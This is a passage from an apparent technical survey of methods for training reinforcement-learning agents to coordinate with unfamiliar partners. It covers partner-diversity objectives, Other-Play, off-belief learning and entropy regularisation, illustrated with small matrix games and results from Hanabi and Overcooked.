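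Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but chance alone would produce about the same result. Four independent choices among four equally likely landmarks would cover 2.73 of them on average, and these sets averaged 2.8. In this game, more seeds would solve the problem. Eight would cover all four landmarks about 62% of the time, and 16 would do so about 96% of the time.

Varying the random seed is a less reliable way to get varied partners when some conventions are harder to find than others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses a matching game with ten actions, divided into groups of one, one, two and six. Two players score if they choose actions from the same group, and the score is the same for every group. A partner that acts at random matches an action from the largest group 60% of the time and an action from the smallest only 10% of the time, so early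 training favours the largest group, and most of the self-play agents settled on it. Sriraman and colleagues then clustered the agents by their cross-play scores and trained a learner with each cluster equally often. This raised the learner's score by up to 40% with test partners spread evenly over the four conventions. But rebalancing can't add a convention that no run has found, so many researchers train the partners to be different.

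### Rewarding different actions

One approach is to reward partners for choosing actions that the rest of the population rarely chooses. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, first average the policies of all n agents:

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) · Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

Each agent plays with a copy of itself, and for action a in state s it receives

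R(s, a) − α · log π̄(a | s),

where R is the game's reward and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large when π̄ gives the action a low probability. On average it equals the entropy of π̄, which measures how evenly the population spreads its choices over the actions.

This entropy is the average randomness of the individual agents plus how much they disagree. In the three-action game, suppose one agent always plays action 1 and another always plays action 2. Their average policy plays each of these actions half the time and has an entropy of 0.69. Two agents that each toss a coin between actions 1 and 2 have the same average policy, so they get the same bonus. But they average 0 with their copies, while the two consistent agents score 2 with theirs, so the game reward favours the consistent pair as long as α is small.

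A large α can make the agents act at random. In Zhao and colleagues' Overcooked experiments, the population's entropy in the Counter Circuit layout rose from 0.99 without the bonus to 1.79 with the largest α they report. That is the highest entropy possible with Overcooked's six actions. Skilled agents could reach it if they divided the actions evenly among themselves in every state, but random play is a much simpler explanation.

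After training the population, Zhao and colleagues train a learner with it, giving the learner more practice with the partners it scores worst with. They rank the partners from 1 (highest score) to n (lowest) and choose each with a probability proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With four partners and β = 1, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This stops the learner from neglecting difficult partners, but it also gives the learner the most practice with any partner that nobody can work with.

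### Rewarding different best responses

An entropy bonus, like McKee and colleagues' measure of action variation, can give credit for different routes to the same place. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call a difference between partners superficial if the same best response suits them all.

Their method, BRDiv, trains a best response alongside each partner. If C(i, j) is the score of partner i with the best response to partner j, BRDiv maximises

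Σᵢ C(i, i) + Σ [C(i, i) − C(i, j)] + Σ [C(i, i) − C(j, i)],

where the last two sums cover every ordered pair with i ≠ j. The first term rewards partners that can score well with somebody. The other two reward a large drop in the score when a partner meets a best response meant for another partner.

In the three-action game, a partner that always plays action 1 and one that always plays action 2 together get a BRDiv score of 4 + 8 + 8 = 20. Two partners that both always play action 1 get only 4, however much they differ in ways that don't affect the best response. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues found that learners trained with BRDiv partners did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal partners than learners whose partners had been trained to vary their actions or movements.

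Rahman, Cui and Stone also state the aim without choosing a number of partners in advance. Their paper, *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, defines a minimum coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner and would no longer do so if any policy were removed. In the three-action game, the set contains all three actions. Action 3 is included because it is the best response to partners that toss a coin between actions 1 and 2. It earns 1 with them, while actions 1 and 2 both average 0.

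Rahman, Cui and Stone show that maximising BRDiv can leave part of this set undiscovered. One of their test games has these payoffs:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **Play 2** | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| **Play 3** | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a method trains three partners, adds up the score each gets with its own best response, and subtracts the sum of all the cross-play scores multiplied by a weight, a. If each partner settles on a different action, the result is 22 − 16a. If one settles on action 1 and two settle on action 2, the result is 22 − 12a, which is higher for every positive a. If a is zero, three partners that all play action 1 do best, with 30. So no value of a makes three different partners the best choice. In the experiments, BRDiv and a similar method called LIPO found only two of the three conventions.

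The proposed replacement, L-BRDiv, turns the cross-play terms into constraints. It maximises the sum of C(i, i) while requiring, for every i ≠ j and a small margin τ, that

C(i, i) ≥ C(i, j) + τ and C(i, i) ≥ C(j, i) + τ.

Two copies of the same partner violate these constraints because their scores are all equal. The three different partners satisfy them because 6 is greater than 4. During training, L-BRDiv raises the penalty on a constraint while the partners violate it and lowers the penalty once they satisfy it, so nobody has to choose a fixed weight.

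L-BRDiv found all three conventions in this game. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found five orders in three of four runs and four orders in the other. Learners trained with its partners did significantly better than learners trained with BRDiv or LIPO partners in three of four games. BRDiv did slightly better in the fourth, where players following different conventions score zero and a fixed weight causes no problems.

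Even L-BRDiv would miss part of the minimum coverage set in the original three-action game. Action 3 earns 1 with every partner, so it can't satisfy the second constraint, which requires a higher score with its own partner than with the others. This does no harm in a single round, because a learner trained with partners that play actions 1 and 2 would discover action 3 for itself.

### Partners that only look incompatible

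A third family of methods trains new partners to score badly with the existing ones. CoMeDi, which Teiletche and colleagues use for comparison, adds partners one at a time. If π* is the existing partner that works best with a new partner π, CoMeDi maximises

J(π, π) − λ · J(π, π*) + μ · M(π, π*).

The first term is the new partner's score with its own copy, and the second penalises a high score with π*. The third addresses the main weakness of such methods, self-sabotage, in which a partner can lower its cross-play score by recognising unfamiliar agents and deliberately playing badly with them.

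The three-action game shows the problem if we add one step. Before choosing an action, each player raises their left or right hand. The partner sees the hand, but it has no effect on the score. The population already contains partner A, which always raises its right hand and plays action 1. Consider four possible additions:

- An honest partner always plays action 2.
- A duplicate behaves exactly like A.
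- A saboteur raises its left hand. It plays action 1 if its partner also raised the left hand and action 2 otherwise.
- A matcher raises its left hand. It plays action 1 if both players raised the same hand and action 2 if they didn't.

Without the third term, the saboteur does as well as the honest partner, because each scores 2 with a copy of itself and −2 with A. But the saboteur adds no new convention. A learner can score 2 with both A and the saboteur by raising its left hand and playing action 1, but it then scores −2 with a stranger who plays action 2.

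CoMeDi addresses this with mixed play. The new partner starts a game with π*, and at a random moment a copy of the new partner replaces π*. M is the reward collected after the switch. Sabotaging the game when paired with an unfamiliar player therefore lowers M, because the new partner and its copy must continue from the resulting bad position. Suppose the switch comes after the players raise their hands, with λ = 0.25 and μ = 1, the settings that Teiletche and colleagues used.

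| New partner | With a copy | With A | Mixed play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Duplicate** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Saboteur** | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| **Matcher** | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4.5 |

Mixed play moves the saboteur from joint first to last. The matcher avoids this drop because both of its copies see that the raised hands differ and both play action 2. It is competent in every situation that mixed play creates, yet a learner can still succeed with both A and the matcher by playing only action 1. Mixed play therefore discourages deliberate failure but doesn't guarantee that the learner will need a new skill.

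BRDiv can also produce saboteurs, since two partners can each require a different password from their best responses. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues restrict the test partners to those with which some policy can score well, but a saboteur meets that condition because it scores well with its copy. In their matrix game, Rahman, Cui and Stone prevented sabotage by hiding all information about the partner. They otherwise prefer not to exclude saboteurs, because real teammates might behave that way. Keeping saboteurs is reasonable if the learner may meet hostile or very rigid partners. If it will work with ordinary people, keeping them seems a poor use of a small population, since each saboteur takes the place of a partner with a convention people might use.

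### Diversity in zero-sum games

In competitive games, measures of diversity have to separate variety from skill. Balduzzi and colleagues do this with a measure called effective diversity. They find the equilibrium mixture of the population, in which agent i has weight pᵢ, and calculate

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ · max(0, φ(i, j)),

where φ(i, j) is the average result of i against j. For three agents that always play rock, paper and scissors, the weights are all 1/3 and each agent beats one other, so the effective diversity is 3 × 1/9, or 1/3. Adding a second agent that always plays rock leaves it at 1/3, because the two rocks share the same total weight. In a series of chess programs where each beats all the earlier ones, the strongest gets all the weight and the effective diversity is zero.

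This idea leads to the rectified Nash training graph, in which useful agents train against opponents they already beat, but Garnelo and colleagues found it no better than self-play in StarCraft II. Effective diversity also depends only on the agents in the population. If a set of strong Go programs all misjudge a surrounded ring of stones, that weakness doesn't lower the set's effective diversity, and fixing it wouldn't raise it, until somebody adds an agent that attacks rings.

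Competitive agents can also differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose one policy draws every game, while another wins half and loses half. Both average zero, but an agent that weights losses more heavily than wins prefers the first, and one that weights wins more heavily prefers the second. A population with both attitudes gives a learner cautious opponents and opponents that gamble, without making any of them play badly. In a game without draws, different risk attitudes have no effect if they apply only to the final result, because every agent prefers the policy that wins more often. In such games, they have to apply to margins of victory or to rewards during the game.

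### Measuring success with varied partners

Testing these methods also requires varied partners, preferably made in a different way from the training partners. *ZSC-Eval*, a 2024 benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, builds test partners by adding rewards and penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate, to the game's ordinary reward. It then selects a set of partners whose best responses behave as differently as possible, and includes less skilled versions of those partners from earlier in training.

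Average scores are hard to interpret with such a mixture, because some partners are much weaker than others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore train an approximate best response to each partner and calculate the learner's best-response proximity:

score of the learner with the partner / score of the best response with the partner.

Suppose a learner scores 60 with a strong partner and 30 with a weak one, while the best response to the strong partner scores 80 and the best response to the weak one scores 30. The learner's proximities are 60/80 = 0.75 and 30/30 = 1, so it could still improve with the strong partner but not with the weak one. Its raw scores alone would suggest that it has more room to improve with the weak partner.

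The measure makes a learner look better than it is if the best response trains badly. It also ignores the quarter of partners with which the learner does worst, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues average only the middle half of the ratios to make the result more stable. They recommend reporting the spread as well, which is important because failure with a few partners is a sign of overfitting.

Five methods were ranked in two kitchens to test whether the benchmark predicts results with people. The table shows how closely the ranking from each type of test partner matched the ranking from human players, where 1 is perfect agreement.

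| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Models imitating people | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Five methods are too few to establish this firmly, since a rank correlation of 0.9 among five items has a p-value of about .08. Still, the result for self-play agents in Counter Circuit is a reason for caution about tests that rely on such agents.

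The methods performed similarly in two of the four most common kitchens in the benchmark, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and ordinary self-play did well in both. A new diversity method can therefore look as good as its rivals in these kitchens because they require few different strategies. The methods differed more when Wang, Zhang and colleagues used kitchens where cooks had to pass ingredients in both directions or share a corridor, and when they added several recipes. Larger populations clearly helped only in the kitchens with several recipes.

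Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods in a football game, in which the learner joins three other players against built-in opponents.

| Method | How the training partners differ | Proximity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No separate partners | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Seeds and skill | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Maximum entropy | Actions | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
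| TrajeDi | Sequences of play | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| HSP | Hidden preferences | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Training with a population of partners helped a great deal here, but making the partners deliberately diverse added at most 0.03 to what different seeds and early checkpoints provided, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

### Partners described in words

Teiletche and colleagues try to avoid partners that differ only superficially by using a language model to design them. The model writes many short descriptions of partners, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and selects the best. It turns each description into a program that chooses actions. A second model checks recordings of the program against the description, and a third suggests corrections. The finished programs serve as fixed training partners.

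Teiletche and colleagues compared this with four other populations in four games. Each population had four partners, except Fictitious Co-Play, which had 12 partners from four seeds. The test partners were four hand-written programs per game that were never shown to the language models. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Game | Self-play partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | CoMeDi | PopGen |
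|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| Foraging | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Predator-Prey | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Overcooked | 63 | 41 | 34 | 86 | 121 |

PopGen had the highest average in every game, but its lead over CoMeDi in Rendezvous and Overcooked is smaller than the variation between runs. The Overcooked lead also comes from a single test partner, which fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen's learner scored 341 with that partner, and CoMeDi's scored 81. CoMeDi did better with the two partners that only serve soup, scoring 141 and 112 to PopGen's 53 with each. PopGen's lowest score with any partner in each Overcooked run averaged 31, with a standard deviation of 45, so some runs still failed with at least one partner.

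Another problem with the Overcooked comparison is that the self-play partners had barely learned to serve soup. Teiletche and colleagues recorded the actions of 20 self-play pairs, and serving soup made up 0% of the actions for every pair. The pairs earned their points from intermediate steps such as loading the pot. The researchers treat this as a lack of variety, since a learner paired with agents that only move onions never has to fetch onions itself. But the training was unfinished, and running it longer might have helped, whereas adding more seeds would not. PopGen uses a language model to program partners, which can serve soup from the start if programmed to, so it changed the partners' skill as well as their variety.

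A separate experiment better isolates the effect of having more distinct partners. Each Overcooked learner trained with eight PopGen partners, but the number of distinct partners among the eight varied. With one or two distinct partners, every learner failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average score by 34%, and adding more made little difference. The training method and the amount of practice stayed the same, so this is good evidence that variety itself helps, at least up to the number of basic roles in the kitchen.

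Teiletche and colleagues also compared two ways of turning the same descriptions into partners. The language model wrote either the partner's program or a reward function used to train the partner with reinforcement learning. The programs matched their descriptions in 66% of recordings, and the trained partners in 43%. Learners did better with the programs in all four games. In Foraging, the trained partners matched only 13% of the time, so a population with very diverse descriptions can be much less diverse in how it plays.

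### Partners that can change their minds

In all the populations so far, the training partners keep to one convention, so the learner's best plan is to work out which one it is and follow. Sriraman and colleagues point out that this teaches the learner to accept a poor convention even when the partner could easily switch to a better one. Their method, ConventionPlay, trains agents in three stages:

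1. Train self-play agents from different seeds and group them by convention, using their cross-play scores.
2. Train adaptable partners, each as a best response to agents from some of the groups but never all of them.
3. Train the final learner with both the fixed agents and the adaptable partners.

The learner in the third stage can't tell at first whether its partner will switch, so it has an incentive to try a better convention and abandon it if the partner doesn't follow.

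Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a 20-round matching game with eight actions, a rendezvous game with six landmarks, and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by one of five routes. The following scores are percentages of the highest possible score in versions where each convention gives a different reward. Most test partners can't reach that score because they don't know the best convention.

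| Test partner | Method | Matching | Rendezvous | Task-Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 56.5 | 38.9 |
| | ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 60.6 | 44.7 |
| **Adaptable, trained** | Fictitious Co-Play | 24.0 | 53.7 | 14.5 |
| | ConventionPlay | 52.6 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| **Adaptable, hand-written** | Fictitious Co-Play | 14.9 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| | ConventionPlay | 17.2 | 36.6 | 58.6 |

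Testing with the trained adaptable partners favours ConventionPlay, because the researchers made them by the same procedure as its training partners. The hand-written partners are a fairer test. With them, ConventionPlay's advantage in the matching game shrinks from 29 points to about 2, but it remains large in Task-Relay. Agents trained by other methods often got stuck there, with agent and partner each waiting for the other to choose a route.

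Trying a better convention reduces performance when the partner can't follow. In the matching game, ConventionPlay resisted for three to six rounds when a fixed partner was committed to the worst convention, while most other methods adopted the partner's convention within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5%, although in one version of Task-Relay, ConventionPlay was about seven points behind the best method. When all conventions gave the same reward, there was little reason to lead, and ConventionPlay did only slightly better than Fictitious Co-Play with trained adaptable partners in Rendezvous and Task-Relay.

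ConventionPlay's fixed agents came from ordinary seeds, which Sriraman and colleagues found varied enough. The number of seeds explains the apparent contradiction with the rendezvous result from Teiletche and colleagues. ConventionPlay used 30 fixed agents for six landmarks. If each agent is equally likely to choose any landmark, the chance that at least one landmark is never chosen is only about 2.5%.

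### Choosing among specialists

A learner needs to use the variety in its training partners as well as encounter it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and each Alice has her own code for matching signals to numbers. Bob can guess the number or pass. He gains 1 point for a right guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing. He then learns the number.

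If every one-to-one code is equally likely, a Bob who always uses the same code is right a quarter of the time and averages −8 per game, while a Bob who never guesses gets 0. A Bob who declines to guess the first three new signals he sees, but remembers what they meant, knows the whole code after that and averages about 13. No fixed way of interpreting signals can score as well, however many Alices Bob has trained with.

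A single learner could find this strategy, but never guessing is much easier to learn, and training can get stuck there. In the experiment, a single best response did about as well as the proposed method when it trained with few Alices. As the number of Alices grew, the single best response fell behind and settled on one way of playing with every partner.

The proposed method groups the training partners by their cross-play scores and trains a separate best response for each group. It also trains one network per group to predict what a partner from that group intends to do next, such as fetch an onion, and a general network to predict the intentions of partners from all groups. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's and plays that group's best response. The agent starts with a best response chosen at random because it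 has not yet observed its partner.

With ten training partners in Overcooked, the specialists matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens. They did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the researchers varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 and tested each agent with 25 other partners. Both methods improved with more training partners, but the specialists improved more. Performance fell when the researchers removed either the grouping or the prediction of intentions.

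The choice of intentions to predict mattered little. A list of 44 intentions worked best, but lists of 11 and 6 gave similar results. This is encouraging because someone has to write the list for each game. The main limitation is that the training and test partners were made the same way, by giving each agent randomly altered rewards, so the groups probably suited the test partners well. The published error bars also show only the variation between test games, not between repeated training runs.

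### Diversity, skill or adaptation?

The results suggest that deliberate diversity is more a substitute for a large number of seeds than an improvement on them. With four seeds in Rendezvous, the maximum entropy method and CoMeDi clearly beat Fictitious Co-Play. In the experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play had two to three times as many partners as those methods, and it beat both of them with fixed test partners in all nine versions of the three games. The unequal pools make this an unfair test of the objectives, but training a partner to be different also takes computation, which could be used to train more seeds instead. More seeds are a poor substitute for deliberate diversity in a game where some conventions are so hard to find that ordinary seeds almost never reach them.

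Skilled partners may be harder to produce than diverse ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their test partners at the median self-play score and found that, with every kind of training, learners fell further short of the best response when paired with the stronger half. Larger populations also helped less with those partners. They suggest that current methods produce too few partners that are both varied and expert. This makes sense for methods that rely on randomness or early checkpoints, which produce more variety in weak play than in strong play. It also fits the earlier finding by Strouse and colleagues that early checkpoints helped more than extra seeds, because people playing Overcooked for the first time are closer to the weaker half.

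Sriraman and colleagues isolated the learner's effect by training two learners with the same CoMeDi partners. One used CoMeDi's own method, which combines self-play with imitation of the partners. The other was an ordinary best response with a memory of the game so far. With fixed test partners in the rendezvous game, CoMeDi's method scored 17 and the best response scored 38. With adaptable partners in the matching game, CoMeDi's method scored 48 and the best response scored 33. Both differences are larger than most of the differences between diversity objectives in the same games, so a comparison that changes both the learner and the partners can't show that the partners caused any improvement.

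## Can self-play be repaired without a population?

Populations reduce overfitting by giving an agent partners other than itself. Some researchers think a copy is a good partner and that another part of the training causes the overfitting. In the three-action game, the copies benefit from a convention because they see the same action labels and each plays predictably enough for the other to rely on it. Training can change either condition without adding another agent.

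It helps to write the self-play score in a way that isolates the reward for a convention. Let s be the probability that a player chooses action 1 or action 2, and let d be the probability of action 1 minus the probability of action 2. Two copies then average

1 − s² + 2d².

A player that always chooses action 3 has s = d = 0 and scores 1. A player that always chooses action 1 has s = d = 1 and scores 2. The term 2d² is the reward for both copies favouring the same one of the two interchangeable actions.

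### Relabelling the game

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes this term. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the three-action game, the only symmetry besides leaving everything alone is to swap actions 1 and 2. In Hanabi, the researchers used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random relabelling, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. Training then maximises

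average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels changed.

In the three-action game, the term 2d² is twice the product of the two players' differences. Swapping one player's labels changes its difference from d to −d, so the term is 2d² in half of the training games and −2d² in the other half, and it averages zero. This leaves 1 − s², which is highest when s is 0, so the best policy is to always play action 3. Moving a small probability ε from action 3 to action 1 raises the self-play score by ε² but lowers the Other-Play score by the same amount.

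Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can't do better with any other training method, provided that the labels mean nothing to either of them beforehand. They illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. The players score 1 if they pull the same lever, except for one lever that scores only 0.9. If they independently pick from the nine better levers at random, they match a ninth of the time and average 0.11. Other-Play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, and they scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

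In Hanabi, Other-Play raised cross-play scores a lot and hardly affected self-play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The 20 board game club members averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004). The researchers downloaded the self-play agent instead of training it alongside the Other-Play agent, so the difference may not all be due to Other-Play.

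### What relabelling misses

Other-Play has to be given the symmetries, and finding them is computationally hard, which is one reason Cui and colleagues turned to ladders of agents. It's also easy to leave some out. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, Gessler and colleagues relabelled the ingredients and got an Other-Play cross-play score of 47. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports 116.8 for the same kitchen with each cook's view centred on the cook instead of the room. With the original view, the agents had formed conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen, which relabelling ingredients doesn't prevent.

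Even with a complete list of symmetries, Other-Play can have several incompatible solutions. Suppose that playing action 1 with action 3 in the three-action game pays 0.9 instead of 1. Swapping actions 1 and 2 now changes the payoffs, so the game has no symmetry left and Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play. Each convention still scores 2 with itself and −2 with the other.

The same thing happens in Hanabi. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so it still works when the colours are relabelled, but no partner who hadn't trained with the agent would guess it.

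### Taking moves at face value

*Off-Belief Learning* addresses the hidden meanings directly with a method of the same name. An agent in Hanabi chooses its move partly by inferring what its partner knew when giving a hint. In self-play, the agent bases that inference on how its partner actually behaves, so any habit of the partner's can become a code. Off-belief learning instead bases the inference on a fixed reference policy, π₀. The agent learns a policy, π₁, that would be best if everyone had followed π₀ up to now and everyone followed π₁ from now on.

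If h is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards, the value of the agent's situation is

average of V(h), with h drawn from the histories that π₀ makes likely,

where V(h) is the score from that point if all players follow π₁. The usual choice for π₀ is to act at random, like level 0 in K-level reasoning, so a hint of "red" tells the agent only that the card is red.

This makes the result unique. At the last move of the game, π₀ fixes what the player believes about the hidden cards, so it also fixes the value of each action. A formula that gives better actions higher probabilities then determines the policy at that move. The values at the second-last move depend only on fixed beliefs and the last move's policy, so they are fixed too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move back to the start. Ordinary self-play has no such starting point, because how agents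 send signals and how they interpret them depend on each other.

A version of the cat and dog game shows how off-belief learning differs from learning a best response to a random player. Besides using the light, Alice can end the game for 1 point or give up 5 points to lift a barrier and show Bob the pet. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for 0.5. Self-play again turned the light into a private code. A best response to a random Bob is to end the game, since he would not use the information. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as meaningless but answers correctly when he sees the pet. Alice can rely on this because the method assumes that future moves are sensible. She therefore lifts the barrier, and the pair scores 5 even when the two players come from different training runs.

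The guarantee applies only when players take turns. In a one-step game with simultaneous moves, there is no past to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and could settle on action 1 or action 2 in the three-action game. The researchers suggest ordering the players without letting the second see the first one's move. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random. Against a random choice, action 3 earns 1 and each of the others earns a third on average, so the second player chooses action 3, and the pair scores 1 whatever the first player does. But the designers would have to agree on the order, because it can change the outcome.

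In Hanabi, the researchers used each trained policy as the reference for the next, adding one layer of inference each time. The table compares four of these levels with Other-Play.

| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
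| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored nearly 21 without conventions. It knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. In most other cases it knew the rank, and the card was safe to play whatever its colour. Other-Play did well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. Other-Play scored only 4.05 with Color Bot, which shows that relabelling colours doesn't prevent conventions based on rank. Ranks have an order, so they aren't interchangeable, and all the Other-Play runs could settle on signalling with ranks.

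### Adding randomness

Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, and off-belief learning needs a second network to guess hidden cards. Forkel and colleagues found in November 2025 that ordinary self-play can achieve much of the same effect by adjusting α, the coefficient on a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choices. They prove that every finite common-payoff game has a threshold for α above which training from any starting point leads to the same policy. Relabelling the game by any of its symmetries leaves that policy unchanged.

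The proof has two main steps. First, entropy has a single peak, where all actions are equally likely, so a large enough entropy bonus leaves training with only one stationary point. Second, relabelling a stationary point by a symmetry also gives a stationary point. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action in every situation, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to the noisy steps used in real training, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now offer the extension as a conjecture. The theorem does not cover neural networks, so the support for using the method with them comes from experiments.

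In the three-action game, the bonus works against a convention. If a policy splits probability s evenly between actions 1 and 2, introducing a small difference d between their probabilities adds 2d² to the score but takes about αd²/s from the two players' combined bonus. A convention therefore no longer raises the total of score and bonus once α exceeds 2s. At that point s is about 0.55 when score and bonus balance, so the threshold is about 1.10. This agrees with Forkel and colleagues, who found a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

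This much randomness lowers the score during play. At α = 1.2, the policy chooses action 3 only about 44% of the time and scores 0.69 on average. Action 3 is still its most likely choice, though, so an agent that always takes its most likely action after training scores 1. This works more generally because, when training converges, the log-probability of an action is its value divided by α, plus a constant. A larger α therefore makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

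The formula can rank actions wrongly because its values assume an equally random partner. Suppose two players score 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if both choose action 3, and 0 otherwise. With a nearly random partner, actions 1 and 2 each earn about 1 and action 3 earns about 0.67. Actions 1 and 2 are therefore the most likely, and players who pick between them at random average 1.5, whereas they would score 2 if everyone always played action 3.

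Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in the cat and dog game. When showing Bob the pet carried an 8-point penalty, it was still worth 2 points, twice as much as ending the game. But with α above the threshold, Alice ended the game anyway, because a Bob who acts partly at random might see the pet and still guess wrong.

The theorem covers a bonus that makes each decision more random, but some algorithms also reward an agent for reaching situations where it can collect more of the bonus later. Suppose a score of 2 in the three-action game unlocked a second round with ten meaningless actions. The players could earn a large entropy bonus by choosing randomly among those ten, so the bonus itself would reward them for agreeing on action 1 or action 2 in the first round.

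### Results in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai

Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient for Hanabi in one set of runs and then trained new agents with it, to avoid reporting a lucky result. All the agents below took their most likely action at test time.

| Players | Coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
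| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the four- and five-player teams had scored about 0.3 in cross-play. A network that processes public and private information separately raised the five-player score further, to 23.59. The two-player score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by an extension of off-belief learning. Training also took roughly a sixth of the time of a six-level run of off-belief learning, which took more than 240 hours.

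Cross-play also depends on a setting that controls how far training relies on a network's estimate of future rewards instead of the rewards the agent collects. With the coefficient still at 0.05, changing this setting from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered average cross-play from 24.48 to 16.18, though with a very large standard error. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a network with lopsided estimates can push agents towards a convention. The harm from a small coefficient is also less certain, because a second set of four runs at 0.01 averaged 22.78, compared with 15.45 in the first.

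Earlier Overcooked studies used coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1. Forkel and colleagues trained 48 agents at each setting in most of the kitchens and found that cross-play could keep improving up to 0.50. Part of the benefit may come from better coverage, since a cook that moves erratically in training exposes its partner to many more situations. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of conventions.

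The method clearly failed in Yokai. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play. The resulting policies were compatible but very bad, even when the agents took their most likely actions. A plausible reason is that a partner's moves in Yokai convey little about the layout if the partner often acts at random.

### Training in many kitchens

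*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* keeps ordinary self-play and changes the environment in every game. An agent that always cooks in the same kitchen can memorise a routine that fits its copy's routine. If the pots and counters are in different places each game, it has to respond to where things are and what its partner is doing.

The researchers first tested this in a small grid game in which two agents must stand on different green squares. Agents that trained with random positions scored 0.931 with new partners on an arrangement they had never seen. An agent that always responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. Self-play agents that had trained only on that arrangement did poorly with partners from other runs.

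Researchers used a program to generate up to 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens from the wall plans of the five standard ones, and kept the standard kitchens out of training. Agents trained in the generated kitchens still did better with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens than agents trained there by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner partly random and trains a network to predict its actions. In 100 other new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero, but this shows only that they had memorised one kitchen, because their training required nothing more.

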